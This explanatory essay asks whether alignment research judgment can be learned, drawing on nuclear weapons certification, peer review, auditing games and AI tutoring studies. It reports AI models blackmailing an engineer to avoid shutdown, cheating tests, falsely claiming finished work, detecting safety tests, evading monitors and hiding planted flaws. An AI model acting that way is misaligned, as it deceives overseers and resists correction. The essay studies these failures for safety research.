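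In December 2025 they also ran a small blind trial, entering two AI-written proposals in a real selection round for the fellowship. The selectors ranked one last and the other 37th out of 74, and none of them noticed that AI had written the two proposals. Two proposals are too few to show much, but the selectors did judge at least one to be worse than the rest.

The most charitable explanation is that researchers reasonably bet on different approaches. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23 per cent, the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work in new settings. In another 21 per cent, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. One researcher favoured a simple project on whether attacks on a model leave traces, because she thought it was a sensible first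 step. Her colleague found it unoriginal, and they agreed to disagree. Competent people in any field have disagreements like this. About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work, and more time would have resolved many of these.

But some of these bets also suggest that the craft doesn't exist yet. Whether a technique carries over to new settings is a factual question, and people in a field with long experience would often know the answer. Weapons designers also disagreed, but they could settle an argument with a test.

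*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like broader agreement. Of 53 specialists asked to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, 52 named at least one area as both important and tractable. Six of the ten top-rated areas involved better ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities. However, the top area's perfect importance score came from only three people. Respondents also rated only the areas they knew, often their own, so they may still think little of each other's.

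### Editors in an older field

Mature fields also have low agreement, so it is weaker evidence that a field is immature. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, ran a similar test in management research, which has long-established journals with a well-understood ranking. They turned 120 recent articles into short pitches that contained only the research question and the theory behind it. Then they asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to guess which of four journal tiers had published each one.

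The editors barely agreed on which tier each pitch belonged in. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.047, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored higher, 0.307 out of 1, on a measure that gives credit for putting pitches in a similar order, so they shared a rough sense of better and worse but disagreed about where to divide the tiers. The average editor named the right tier 36 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. A panel of 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers managed 32 per cent. Neither career stage nor familiarity with the topic predicted who would do well. Gong and colleagues also cite a review of 48 studies of peer review in which the average kappa was only 0.17.

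Their test differs from the one in alignment. Sorting pitches into four tiers is harder than choosing between two proposals, and editors normally see the methods and results, which the pitches left out. A journal's rank is also a crude measure of an idea's worth. Even so, the comparison shows that an absence of craft can't simply be inferred from 53 per cent agreement. It also suggests that assuming alignment researchers with ten years' experience would agree much more than those with two is risky.

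Management research has a large record of past judgments to learn from, which alignment mostly lacks. Gong and colleagues trained small AI models on 4,479 earlier pitches, each labelled with the tier of the journal that published the article. The models identified the correct tier 55 to 59 per cent of the time, better than the editors did. Individual judges were unreliable, but the models could learn a pattern from thousands of past decisions. If all the editors retired tomorrow, their successors could recover much of the field's taste from its journals.

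Alignment's record is much thinner. An AI classifier found 2,328 safety papers accepted at the three machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026. Only 9 were about control, which means keeping an AI system safe even if it tries to get round its safeguards. Only 5 were about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the fault. Both topics were among the main subjects of the proposals that Baig and colleagues started from. A lot of alignment work appears in blog posts and preprints, which no editor ranks, so these counts understate how much has been written. But they show how few of the field's decisions about quality a later learner could study. Even with a fuller record, a learner could learn only what the field preferred, which might not be what makes systems safe.

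### Whether alignment researchers build on one another

In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that quadrupling a team of highly skilled researchers would not finish the job in anything like a quarter of the time. He observed that each new person with the vision to lead set off in a new direction. By his account, adding John Wentworth did not speed up Paul Christiano or Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programmes did not help each other, though assistants might double a leader's speed. Soares had tried several times, without success, to get leading researchers to pursue one direction together.

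He didn't consider this a fault, because young fields often grow that way, but he drew a worrying conclusion from it. If every leader's approach needed 30 years of study to succeed, then even with more leaders, the solution would come no sooner than 30 years after the first one started.

One mathematical reply to Soares's worry is that independent approaches can shorten the wait as much as working together would. If each approach takes 30 years on average, and is equally likely to succeed in any given year however long it has already run, then the first success among *n* approaches comes after an average of 30/*n* years, or three years for ten approaches. The worry returns if every approach has a minimum length. If each takes 15 years plus a random period averaging another 15, ten approaches take an average of 15 + 15/10, or 16.5 years, and a hundred save little more than a year beyond that.

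Others replied that most directions probably lead nowhere, but somebody has to explore each one to find out, and later researchers can then read about the dead ends instead of repeating them. Another commenter mostly blamed the nature of the subject, but also partly blamed culture, since alignment researchers enjoy inventing their own frameworks and nobody makes them build on earlier work, as academic reviewers would.

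The field has also changed since Soares wrote. According to MATS Research, most organisations now start with one person's new agenda, and everyone else iterates on it. So researchers' efforts do add up within an agenda, even if the agendas stay separate.

The anthropologist who studied Los Alamos thought that its knowledge survived retirements because it depended on how hundreds of people worked together. If alignment judgment is instead split among a few leaders and their followers, a handful of departures could end a line of research. The field would lose only that approach, though, and people working on other approaches might not miss it.

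### Skill with last year's models

Sims found that weapons craft changed form after testing stopped, but the warheads stayed much the same. AI companies replace their models every few months, and alignment researchers have to learn each new one.

Some of what they know goes out of date as a result. Several teams at leading AI companies told MATS Research that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. Research topics have changed about as fast. Among safety papers at the three conferences, the largest topic from 2020 to 2022 was robustness against inputs designed to fool a model. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, overtook it in 2023, and work on deception and monitoring grew from almost nothing. In the *TASTE* study, Baig and colleagues told raters that the scoring guide's example of an excellent idea would have earned top marks in December 2024.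 The date shows only that somebody has since done the work, and the judgment that the idea was good still holds.

Changes that break a researcher's rules of thumb are more troubling. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes concerns that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour. In early December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's news digest *AI safety* carried a report that OpenAI finds its newer models increasingly able to detect safety tests and adapt their answers. A researcher who learned what a clean test result means from models that could not recognise a test will read too much into the same result from a model that can. NASA had a similar problem with Avcoat when its experience from Apollo was no longer a guide to a capsule that flew differently.

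No one knows how quickly alignment judgment becomes outdated, but the management study offers a rough comparison. Gong and colleagues trained one model on publication decisions from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles from after June 2025. It got 46.7 per cent of the tiers right, compared with 58.3 per cent for the same model trained on recent decisions. Guessing would get 25 per cent, so the older model kept about two-thirds of the newer one's advantage over chance after a gap of five years. Its main error was poor calibration, as it rated too many pitches exceptional by current standards. Alignment judgment probably becomes outdated faster, because AI models change more quickly than what management scholars study. General habits, such as looking for a duller explanation of an exciting result, should last longer than skill with a particular technique.

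Because alignment skills go out of date, stored skill is less valuable and continuous practice is more valuable. Someone who trained in 2026 and then stopped might have little to offer in 2031, while a person who kept working through each generation of models would have seen several rules of thumb fail and learned something about how that happens.

### What waiting would cost

If shared craft is this thin, letting it lapse would destroy little, and far less than the weapons laboratories had to lose in 1992. The field would lose a few years of experience from several hundred people, but much of that is engineering skill that the AI industry would keep, and some of the rest would soon be out of date anyway.

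But the weapons and rocket programmes also had far more to rebuild from. People returning to alignment after a gap would find the papers and code intact, and could rerun any old models somebody had kept. They would find few veterans, because few exist now, and no agreed standard for telling whether their judgment was as good as their predecessors', let alone good enough.

So the main loss from waiting would be the craft that never formed, and its size depends on how much craft people would have developed through practice. The management study gives some reason to doubt that they would have developed much. Its editors had spent years judging research, yet they were only slightly better at it than people at the start of their careers.

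## How can alignment judgment be learned when no test settles who was right?

Long experience makes some professionals good judges but leaves others, like the management editors, little better than beginners. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to explain why in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how experts' intuitions go wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuitions were usually good. The two psychologists expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

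They settled on two conditions. The work has to be regular, so that noticeable cues reliably indicate what will happen next. The person also needs a chance to learn those cues, which takes long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers went through particular cases with them to identify the cues, some of which were missing from the medical literature, and then used those cues to train new nurses. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed expert forecasters for about fifteen years, they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

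Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own hunches come true.

Feeling sure of a judgment doesn't show that it is right, either. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt he could tell how each would turn out. He kept feeling this even after statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments were almost worthless. Experts are also better at some parts of their work than others. Auditors who are good with hard figures, such as unpaid invoices, may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and neither they nor onlookers can easily tell where their skill ends.

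### From nuclear tests to certification

Weapons designers before 1992 met both conditions reasonably well. The physics stayed the same from one test to the next, and a designer who had committed to a prediction learned from the test how far off it was. But designers had few chances to learn, and even John Richter had only 42 warheads to learn from in his career. The tests also taught them more about whether a design worked than about why their code had been right.

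Even with nuclear testing, designers had to infer that the warheads they vouched for would work, because a test destroyed the weapon and they could test only others of the same design. An anthropologist who began fieldwork at Livermore in 1987 raises this point in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*.

After 1992 the work stayed fairly regular, but nobody could check whether a complete judgment about a warhead was right. Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer who supported a test ban, had wanted to keep the work as regular as possible, so he argued for replacing old warheads with identical copies of tested designs. Russia's approach was closer to this. American warheads instead change under stockpile stewardship as the laboratories refurbish them, and experts judge that the changes don't matter.

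Parts of a weapons designer's job still produce surprises. The stockpile stewardship program paid for the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore. In 2012 a Department of Energy report said that the laser's shots were not producing the energies that the codes had predicted. Its former director had also forecast that a shot would release more energy than the laser put in by the end of that year, but none did until December 2022. Failures like these are useful to designers because they contradict a definite prediction.

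Designers told the anthropologist that they were confident about the warheads themselves because the experiments and codes supported the same conclusions and the designers largely agreed with one another. Kahneman and Klein accept agreement among peers as a sign of expertise only where there is evidence that it correlates with objective success. The consensus at Livermore had reversed within ten years, with the lab first insisting that the arsenal needed tests and then saying that it didn't.

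Even the closest parallel, certifying warheads without tests, makes alignment look better off than it is. The first people to certify warheads this way had learned from real tests. One senior designer said in 1995 that an inexperienced designer with a simulation code was like a drunk driver, wrongly convinced of their own excellent judgment. He could say so because his generation had watched codes fail. They also kept the measurements from the old tests, so their successors can check new simulations against them. Alignment has no people with that experience and no comparable records, because nobody has yet vouched for an AI system much more capable than people and then found out whether they were right.

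### Why practice alone may not teach

Researchers who work on AI capabilities get quick, clear feedback because they can train a model, measure it, change something and measure again. Alignment researchers most want to know whether a deployed model would take a harmful action if it could. Bowkis and colleagues explain that researchers can't safely test this by giving a powerful system the opportunity, so they use proxies and judge how much these imply about what the model would do.

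Suppose that after a new kind of training, testers catch a model in fewer deceptions. The model may have become more honest, better at deceiving them, or better at recognizing when they would catch it. Its score improves in all three cases, so people can't learn to tell the cases apart by seeing many such scores.

Reviewing AI-written research has a similar flaw, because reviewers seldom find out about the mistakes they miss. Developers train research agents on human approval, so Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes that remain after training to be concentrated among those that people overlook. Some may also be mistakes that no human colleague would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer could do this work for years and grow steadily more confident, as Kahneman did when assessing officer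 candidates, but would have no equivalent of the officer school's results to check those judgments against.

Errors are much easier to count when somebody knows the answer beforehand. For example, on impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and in 29 per cent of samples OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished.

Science has often progressed despite poor individual judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing corrects errors in this way, but it works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify. In alignment, the test that exposes an error might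 be the deployment of a dangerous system.

Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies in which mechanical rules predicted better than professionals in 63 and worse in only 8. Much of the advantage comes from consistency, because people often judge the same case differently on different days. But building such a rule requires many similar cases with a reliable, measurable outcome, and conditions stable enough that the rule won't soon be obsolete. Alignment researchers have neither for the question of whether a very capable AI system is safe, so they can't replace judgment with a formula there.

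### Ten papers and one shared assumption

Another difficulty is that safety assessments combine many results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). The strength of the combined evidence depends heavily on whether the papers could all be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose the system is equally likely to be safe or scheming before anyone reads the ten papers. Each paper reports "not scheming" with probability 0.8 if the system is safe and 0.4 if it is scheming. All ten report "not scheming".

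If the papers' errors are independent, the probabilities multiply:

- If the system is safe, the chance of ten such reports is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107.
- If it is scheming, the chance is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.000105.
- The first number is 1,024 times the second. Since the two possibilities began level, the chance that the system is scheming is now 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same assumption about how AI systems work, and that there is a 20 per cent chance it is false. If it is false, the methods can't detect scheming, and each paper has an 80 per cent chance of reporting "not scheming" whether or not the system is scheming.

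- If the system is safe, the chance of ten such reports is still 0.8¹⁰, or 0.1074, because the assumption makes no difference.
- If it is scheming, there are two ways to get the same ten reports. The assumption may be true and the papers unlucky, which has probability 0.8 × 0.4¹⁰, or 0.0001. Or the assumption may be false, which gives 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰, or 0.0215. Together these come to 0.0216.
- The chance that the system is scheming is therefore 0.0216 / (0.0216 + 0.1074), or about 17 per cent.

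The same ten papers leave a risk about 170 times as large. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of papers, all reporting "not scheming", and for a case where the shared assumption is only 1 per cent likely to be false.

| Papers | Chance of scheming if errors are independent | With a 1% chance of a false shared assumption | With a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 34% | 38% |
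| 5 | 3% | 4% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 17% |

In the last column, ten extra papers barely reduce the risk, which cannot fall below 0.2/1.2, or one in six, however many are added. A single paper of the same strength that did not depend on the assumption would reduce the risk from 17 to 9 per cent. Readers should also become more suspicious of the assumption when all ten papers agree, because the chance that it is false rises from 20 to 33 per cent.

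The example is deliberately extreme. A false assumption might weaken real evidence without making it worthless, and careful researchers vary their methods. But even a 1 per cent chance of a shared fault makes the risk eleven times the figure that assumes independence. The arithmetic is easy, but it takes judgment to notice which assumptions the papers share and to estimate how likely those are to be false. People do this badly by default. Kahneman and Klein warn that redundant, flimsy evidence tends to make people too confident, because they respond to how consistent it is.

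Bowkis and colleagues list other things that studies can share without anybody noticing. Research agents may have the same weights and training data, and human reviewers may have the same biases. These links can also change suddenly: if a new system learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't fails at once. Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies have proposed drawing such dependencies as a network of probabilities, which would help reviewers with the links they know about.

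Some of this skill can be practised. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI agents on collections of events whose outcomes are known and correlated, and people could train on the same collections. Klein's "premortem" may also help. Team members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and take two minutes to write down why. A safety team could imagine that all ten papers were wrong and look for one explanation for all the errors.

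### A better score and the same model

Anthropic ran into the problem with proxies while trying to fix a fault in its own models. In fictional dilemmas used as a test, Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first generated similar dilemmas and trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation. This cut Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the transcripts also showed the model reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1 per cent.

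Training on cases like the test almost eliminated the fault on the test itself, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which looked at a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained partly on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic trained with other methods.

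The typhoid doctor spread the disease by the way he checked for it. In this case, the remedy changed the measured result but left much of the fault in place, so a researcher with only that measurement would have concluded that the remedy worked.

Kutasov and colleagues avoided that mistake because they had held back a second measure. It also helped them find a better method, which was to train the model on conversations where a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this text matched the result from 85 million tokens of imitation test cases, and the model also did better on the held-back audits. They therefore learned something about which training carries over to new situations. But the audits are proxies too, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action.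 A held-back measure also stops being independent once somebody trains on cases like it.

Lindsey, a member of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers who learned to judge models by reading their written reasoning are therefore losing one of their cues.

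Events sometimes settle who was right. Lindsey mentions Claude and other AI systems attacking real people's computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic admits in its account of some of these incidents that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules.

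This is the kind of feedback NASA got from the damaged heat shield, but it came late and through actual misconduct. It can also correct only audits that were too optimistic, because a month without incidents could mean either that the model is safe or that it hasn't yet had an opportunity to misbehave.

### What cheap experiments can teach

Alignment researchers have one large advantage over weapons designers, who might wait years for a test. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes automated research on ten kinds of alignment failure, in which the AI systems doing the research tried out a method by training a model for about 30 minutes on one processor. At that rate, 42 trials, one for each of John Richter's warheads, would take about 21 hours. Researchers can also rerun an exact copy of a model with one thing changed,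 which nobody could do with an exploded warhead.

Kutasov and colleagues used this freedom to find out why their advice conversations worked, removing one step at a time from the process that produced the conversations. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, compared with 1 per cent when the step was included. A researcher who guesses the result of such an experiment beforehand gets the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein call for, and could become skilled at predicting how models respond to training.

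Some teams now choose their work for this reason. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to fully understand models and would tie its research to objective proxy tasks for particular safety goals.

However, the regularities that people learn this way concern the proxy. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction between failures that a public benchmark can measure and tasks that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. Someone could become very good at raising benchmark scores without better understanding what the scores imply about a model's aims. This is the patchy expertise that Kahneman and Klein describe, and it can lead to the same overconfidence.

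### Models with planted flaws

Researchers can also create a question with a known answer by planting the flaw themselves. In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. In a 2025 game, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden aim of exploiting the system that scored its answers.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models for such exercises. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each one in four models, using different kinds of training, and taught the models not to admit to it. An AI agent then investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. Using only ordinary conversation, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the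 time. With the most useful tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of plain text, it succeeded 58 per cent of the time.

Trainees would learn more from the agent's failures than from its successes. One tool altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. In other cases the agent had the right evidence and misread it. For example, it had summaries showing that a model grew more enthusiastic as conversations went on, which was the planted behaviour, but it attributed this to sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis was easier than thinking of the right one. A human trainee could make the same mistakes and learn of them the same day.

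What the trainee learned would depend on how somebody had planted the flaw. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker concealment training. It succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time with models that had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger concealment training. On these harder models, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than plain conversation. Anyone who practised only on the easier models would learn to trust tools that worsen results on the harder ones.

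Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of model future systems will resemble. They also suspect that flaws that arise on their own are more diffuse than planted ones, and so harder to find. All 56 models have a planted flaw, so they give practice in finding flaws but not in deciding when a model has no serious ones, which a safety assessment also has to do.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) comes closer to that decision, because its auditors had to say which of ten models were deliberately underperforming. But only one team played, and it could not play again once it knew the answers, so nobody could calculate a reliable detection rate. Some methods picked out the right models afterwards, but this is only weak evidence that they work, since the people using them already knew the answers. For training, this means that a person can be tested on each model only once.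 After a few rounds, trainees will also have learned what sort of fault the designers tend to plant.

People who monitor AI systems could train in a similar way. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of transcripts that exploit the blind spots of leading AI monitors. Trainees could look for the misconduct concealed in the transcripts, then compare their findings with the people who put it there.

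### Finished research and expert-graded tasks

Completed studies are another source of known answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing AI agents on studies whose results are too recent for the agents to have seen in training. People could use studies they have not read in the same way. For example, a trainee could read the plan for *Teaching Claude Why*, predict whether 3 million tokens of ethical advice could match 85 million tokens of imitation test cases, and then check the results. A few dozen such exercises would show whether someone's predictions were any good and where they tended to go wrong, without any new experiments.

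Published papers leave out most of what went wrong during the research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using the logs of finished projects, including meeting notes, drafts and code, and asking an agent to continue from partway through. A person could use the same exercise to practice deciding what to try next, which they would hardly learn from a finished paper.

The record still covers only the experiments that somebody ran, so it can't show how rejected proposals would have turned out. The ten researchers in the *TASTE* study disagreed mostly about untested proposals like these. A known result may also be wrong. If a whole field has misread a proxy, trainees who learn to predict its findings will learn to misread the proxy too.

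Bowkis and colleagues also suggest tasks that an expert can grade but a novice cannot. A novice judging a specialist's work is in roughly the same position as alignment researchers will be with AI systems that know more than they do. The novice can try different kinds of help, such as listening to two AI systems argue opposite sides, and the expert then says whether the novice's verdict was right. This teaches people how to judge work they could not have done themselves, and when to distrust a persuasive explanation. It also lets researchers compare methods of supervision by measuring how much closer each one brings novices to the expert's answer.

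The exercise depends on having an expert who is right. Alignment experts disagree too much to fill that role on many questions, so the tasks would have to come mostly from fields with firmer answers, such as mathematics or programming. It is uncertain whether the skill would carry over to alignment, because expertise tends to be patchy in Kahneman and Klein's account. The expert can also catch only mistakes that they don't share, so a trainee gets no practice with arguments that would fool everyone available to check them.

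## Could AI tutors train alignment experts faster than earlier fields trained theirs?

Exercises like these need someone to pick the next case, press the trainee for reasons and explain what went wrong. In weapons design, senior designers did this between their other duties, but alignment has few senior people who could do the same.

An AI tutor could take over much of this teaching because it can be available to each trainee at any hour. Burns (2026) explains in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* that older tutoring software mostly chose its replies from a script and struggled with questions the script didn't cover. A tutor built on a language model can base its next question on what the student has just written and comment on open-ended answers, which suits alignment because a trainee's answer is usually an argument.

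The tutor can also set more practice cases than any weapons apprentice saw, though each case needs a known answer. It can draw on the whole published literature too, but this is probably the least useful advantage on its own, since better document search has done little to shorten the training of weapons designers.

### Classroom trials

A trial in a Harvard physics course for life-science students in autumn 2023 compared an AI tutor with active-learning classes, where students learn together with an instructor. The 194 participants had two lessons in consecutive weeks. In the first week, one group attended class while the other worked at home with the AI tutor, and the groups swapped in the second week. Students averaged 4.4 on the test after an AI lesson and 3.6 after a class, according to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), and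 their gains over the test beforehand were about twice as large with the AI tutor. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports that students also spent less time learning with the AI tutor.

However, a class is easier to outperform than a good human tutor. Burns also points out that the instructors had given the AI tutor step-by-step solutions, so it never had to work out the physics itself. The team recommended using it to introduce students to difficult material, so that teachers could spend class time on advanced problem-solving. Alignment judgment is more like advanced problem-solving than like learning material for the first time.

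*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) compared an AI tutor with human ones. The trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools, all using an online maths platform. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform randomly assigned them either pre-written hints or a chat with a tutor. It also chose at random whether the tutor was a person or LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching.

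Pupils then tried the same question again. They got it right 93.0 per cent of the time after a chat with LearnLM, 91.2 per cent after a chat with a person and 65.4 per cent after a hint. A better test of learning was the first question on the next topic, which they answered without help. Here the figures were 66.2 per cent for LearnLM, 60.7 per cent for human tutors and 56.2 per cent for hints. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors is uncertain, since the 95 per cent interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points.

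Human tutors supported LearnLM in this trial by checking all its messages before pupils saw them and changing about a quarter. The model also received an explanation of the misconception behind each wrong answer.

In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), AI tutors worked unsupervised and wrote their own lesson plans, practice questions and answer keys. The 2,383 participants first took a 27-question test modelled on one section of the GRE, an admissions exam for American graduate schools. They then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching educational videos on other subjects. After that, they took a second test without help.

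AI tutoring raised scores by 6.15 percentage points more than the videos did, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers. People with AI tutors gained 0.58 points less than people with human tutors, with a 90 per cent interval from −2.18 to +1.03. Northcutt and colleagues count the two kinds of tutoring as equivalent because the whole interval lies within 4.09 points of zero. When they analysed the sections separately, the quantitative results met this standard but the verbal results did not.

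The researchers tested people straight after the lesson, so the study can't show how much anyone remembered a month later. They also had no group that only did practice questions, and practice alone might have produced some of the gain. Handshake AI, which funded the study, recruited the participants through its own platform.

If these results carried over to alignment, an hour with an AI tutor would teach an apprentice about as much as an hour with a devoted master, so switching to the AI would save no time. But most apprentices have no such master. The cheapest AI tutor in the study passed the equivalence test and cost about 7 cents a session, while the market rate for a human tutor was $75 an hour. AI tutoring may therefore increase the number of trained people more than it speeds up any one person's training.

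### Trials closer to professional work

In surgical training, experts grade how well a trainee performs, which is a closer test of craft than a multiple-choice exam. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pooled four studies with 268 participants and found, with low certainty, that trainees got slightly higher grades with AI tutoring than with expert instruction. A second review, *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training*, covered 281 medical students with no surgical experience, so its results apply only to the start of training and not to the years surgeons spend learning when not to operate.

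The Digital Tutor is the most dramatic case of a machine teaching in weeks what usually takes years of experience. DARPA, the US military's research agency, developed it to train Navy computer specialists, well before today's language models. Fletcher and Morrison (2015), in *Accelerating Development of Expertise*, explain that such a tutor is desirable because technical expertise takes years of practice, which makes it expensive and scarce. IDA, the defence research institute where they worked, compared three groups of twelve sailors. The first had spent 16 weeks with the tutor, the second had taken 35 weeks of courses, and the third averaged 9.2 years' experience in the fleet. The tutored sailors outperformed both other groups.

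Twelve people per group is a small sample, and the veterans had spent those years working rather than studying. The subject also helped, because a repaired computer network either works or doesn't, so the tutor's designers could know which answers were right. The comparison with the 35-week courses measures teaching speed more fairly, and there the tutor produced better results in slightly less than half the time.

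### What Go professionals learned from a stronger player

The students, pupils and sailors in these trials were beginners, whereas professional Go players were already experts when a much stronger program appeared. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, and Leela Zero and other free programs of the same kind became available in October 2017.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professional Go players between 2014 and 2020. For each move, a program estimated the player's chance of winning after the move played and after the program's own choice. On average, the program's choice gave a chance about 3.5 percentage points higher.

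The gap narrowed after the free programs came out, but professionals seem to have learned little from watching AlphaGo's moves. AlphaGo showed only the moves it played, while the free programs also showed how they rated a position and how they would respond to each alternative move. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that seeing this reasoning made the difference, but their data can't fully separate its effect from that of access, because the free programs were also the first that players could query whenever they liked.

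*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment in Go. Players who were serving in the Korean army when the new software appeared couldn't use it and did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The paper also cites a study in which move quality rose by about two percentage points and levelled off in less than two years, with younger players gaining considerably more than older ones.

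*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) goes back much further, covering 5.8 million decisions by professionals between 1950 and 2021, and looks at the first 60 moves of each game. The quality of decisions rose after the programs appeared, and players memorising the programs' usual openings did not fully explain the rise. Players were also trying more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be good.

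*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the separate fights on a board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Modern professionals leave more of these fights unresolved at once, much as Go programs do. But the increase began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo, when Go software was far weaker than the best human players. Professionals still make more errors as the fights accumulate, so they have learned to enter harder positions but have not fully learned to handle them.

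### Chess records and four grandmasters

Chess players have had strong computer opponents for longer, and the effect on the best of them has been gradual. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players between 1985 and 2021. The top twenty improved without a sudden jump, but the best players under 20 improved sharply around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet arrived together. The self-taught engines of the late 2010s had no visible effect on the top players, perhaps because older engines already beat everyone. Earlier research had found that chess computers helped only players weaker than the computer.

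The age of the youngest chess grandmaster gives a rough idea of how much faster people now reach the top. Bobby Fischer set the record in 1958 at 15 years and 6 months, and it stood until 1991. By 2002 it had fallen to 12 years and 7 months, and it is now 12 years and 4 months. If Fischer and the current record holder had both started at age six, the time needed would have fallen from 9.5 years to 6.3, a 1.5-fold speed-up. Prodigies may not be typical of other learners, and some of the gain may come from the opponents and game records they found online rather than from engines. Still, the gain over six decades was far less than tenfold, even though engines can evaluate every move.

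In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach top chess players something that no human knew. They searched the internal activity of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, for patterns that distinguished the plans it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped another program play better, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Then they dropped any remaining patterns that human games could explain as well as AlphaZero's own games could.

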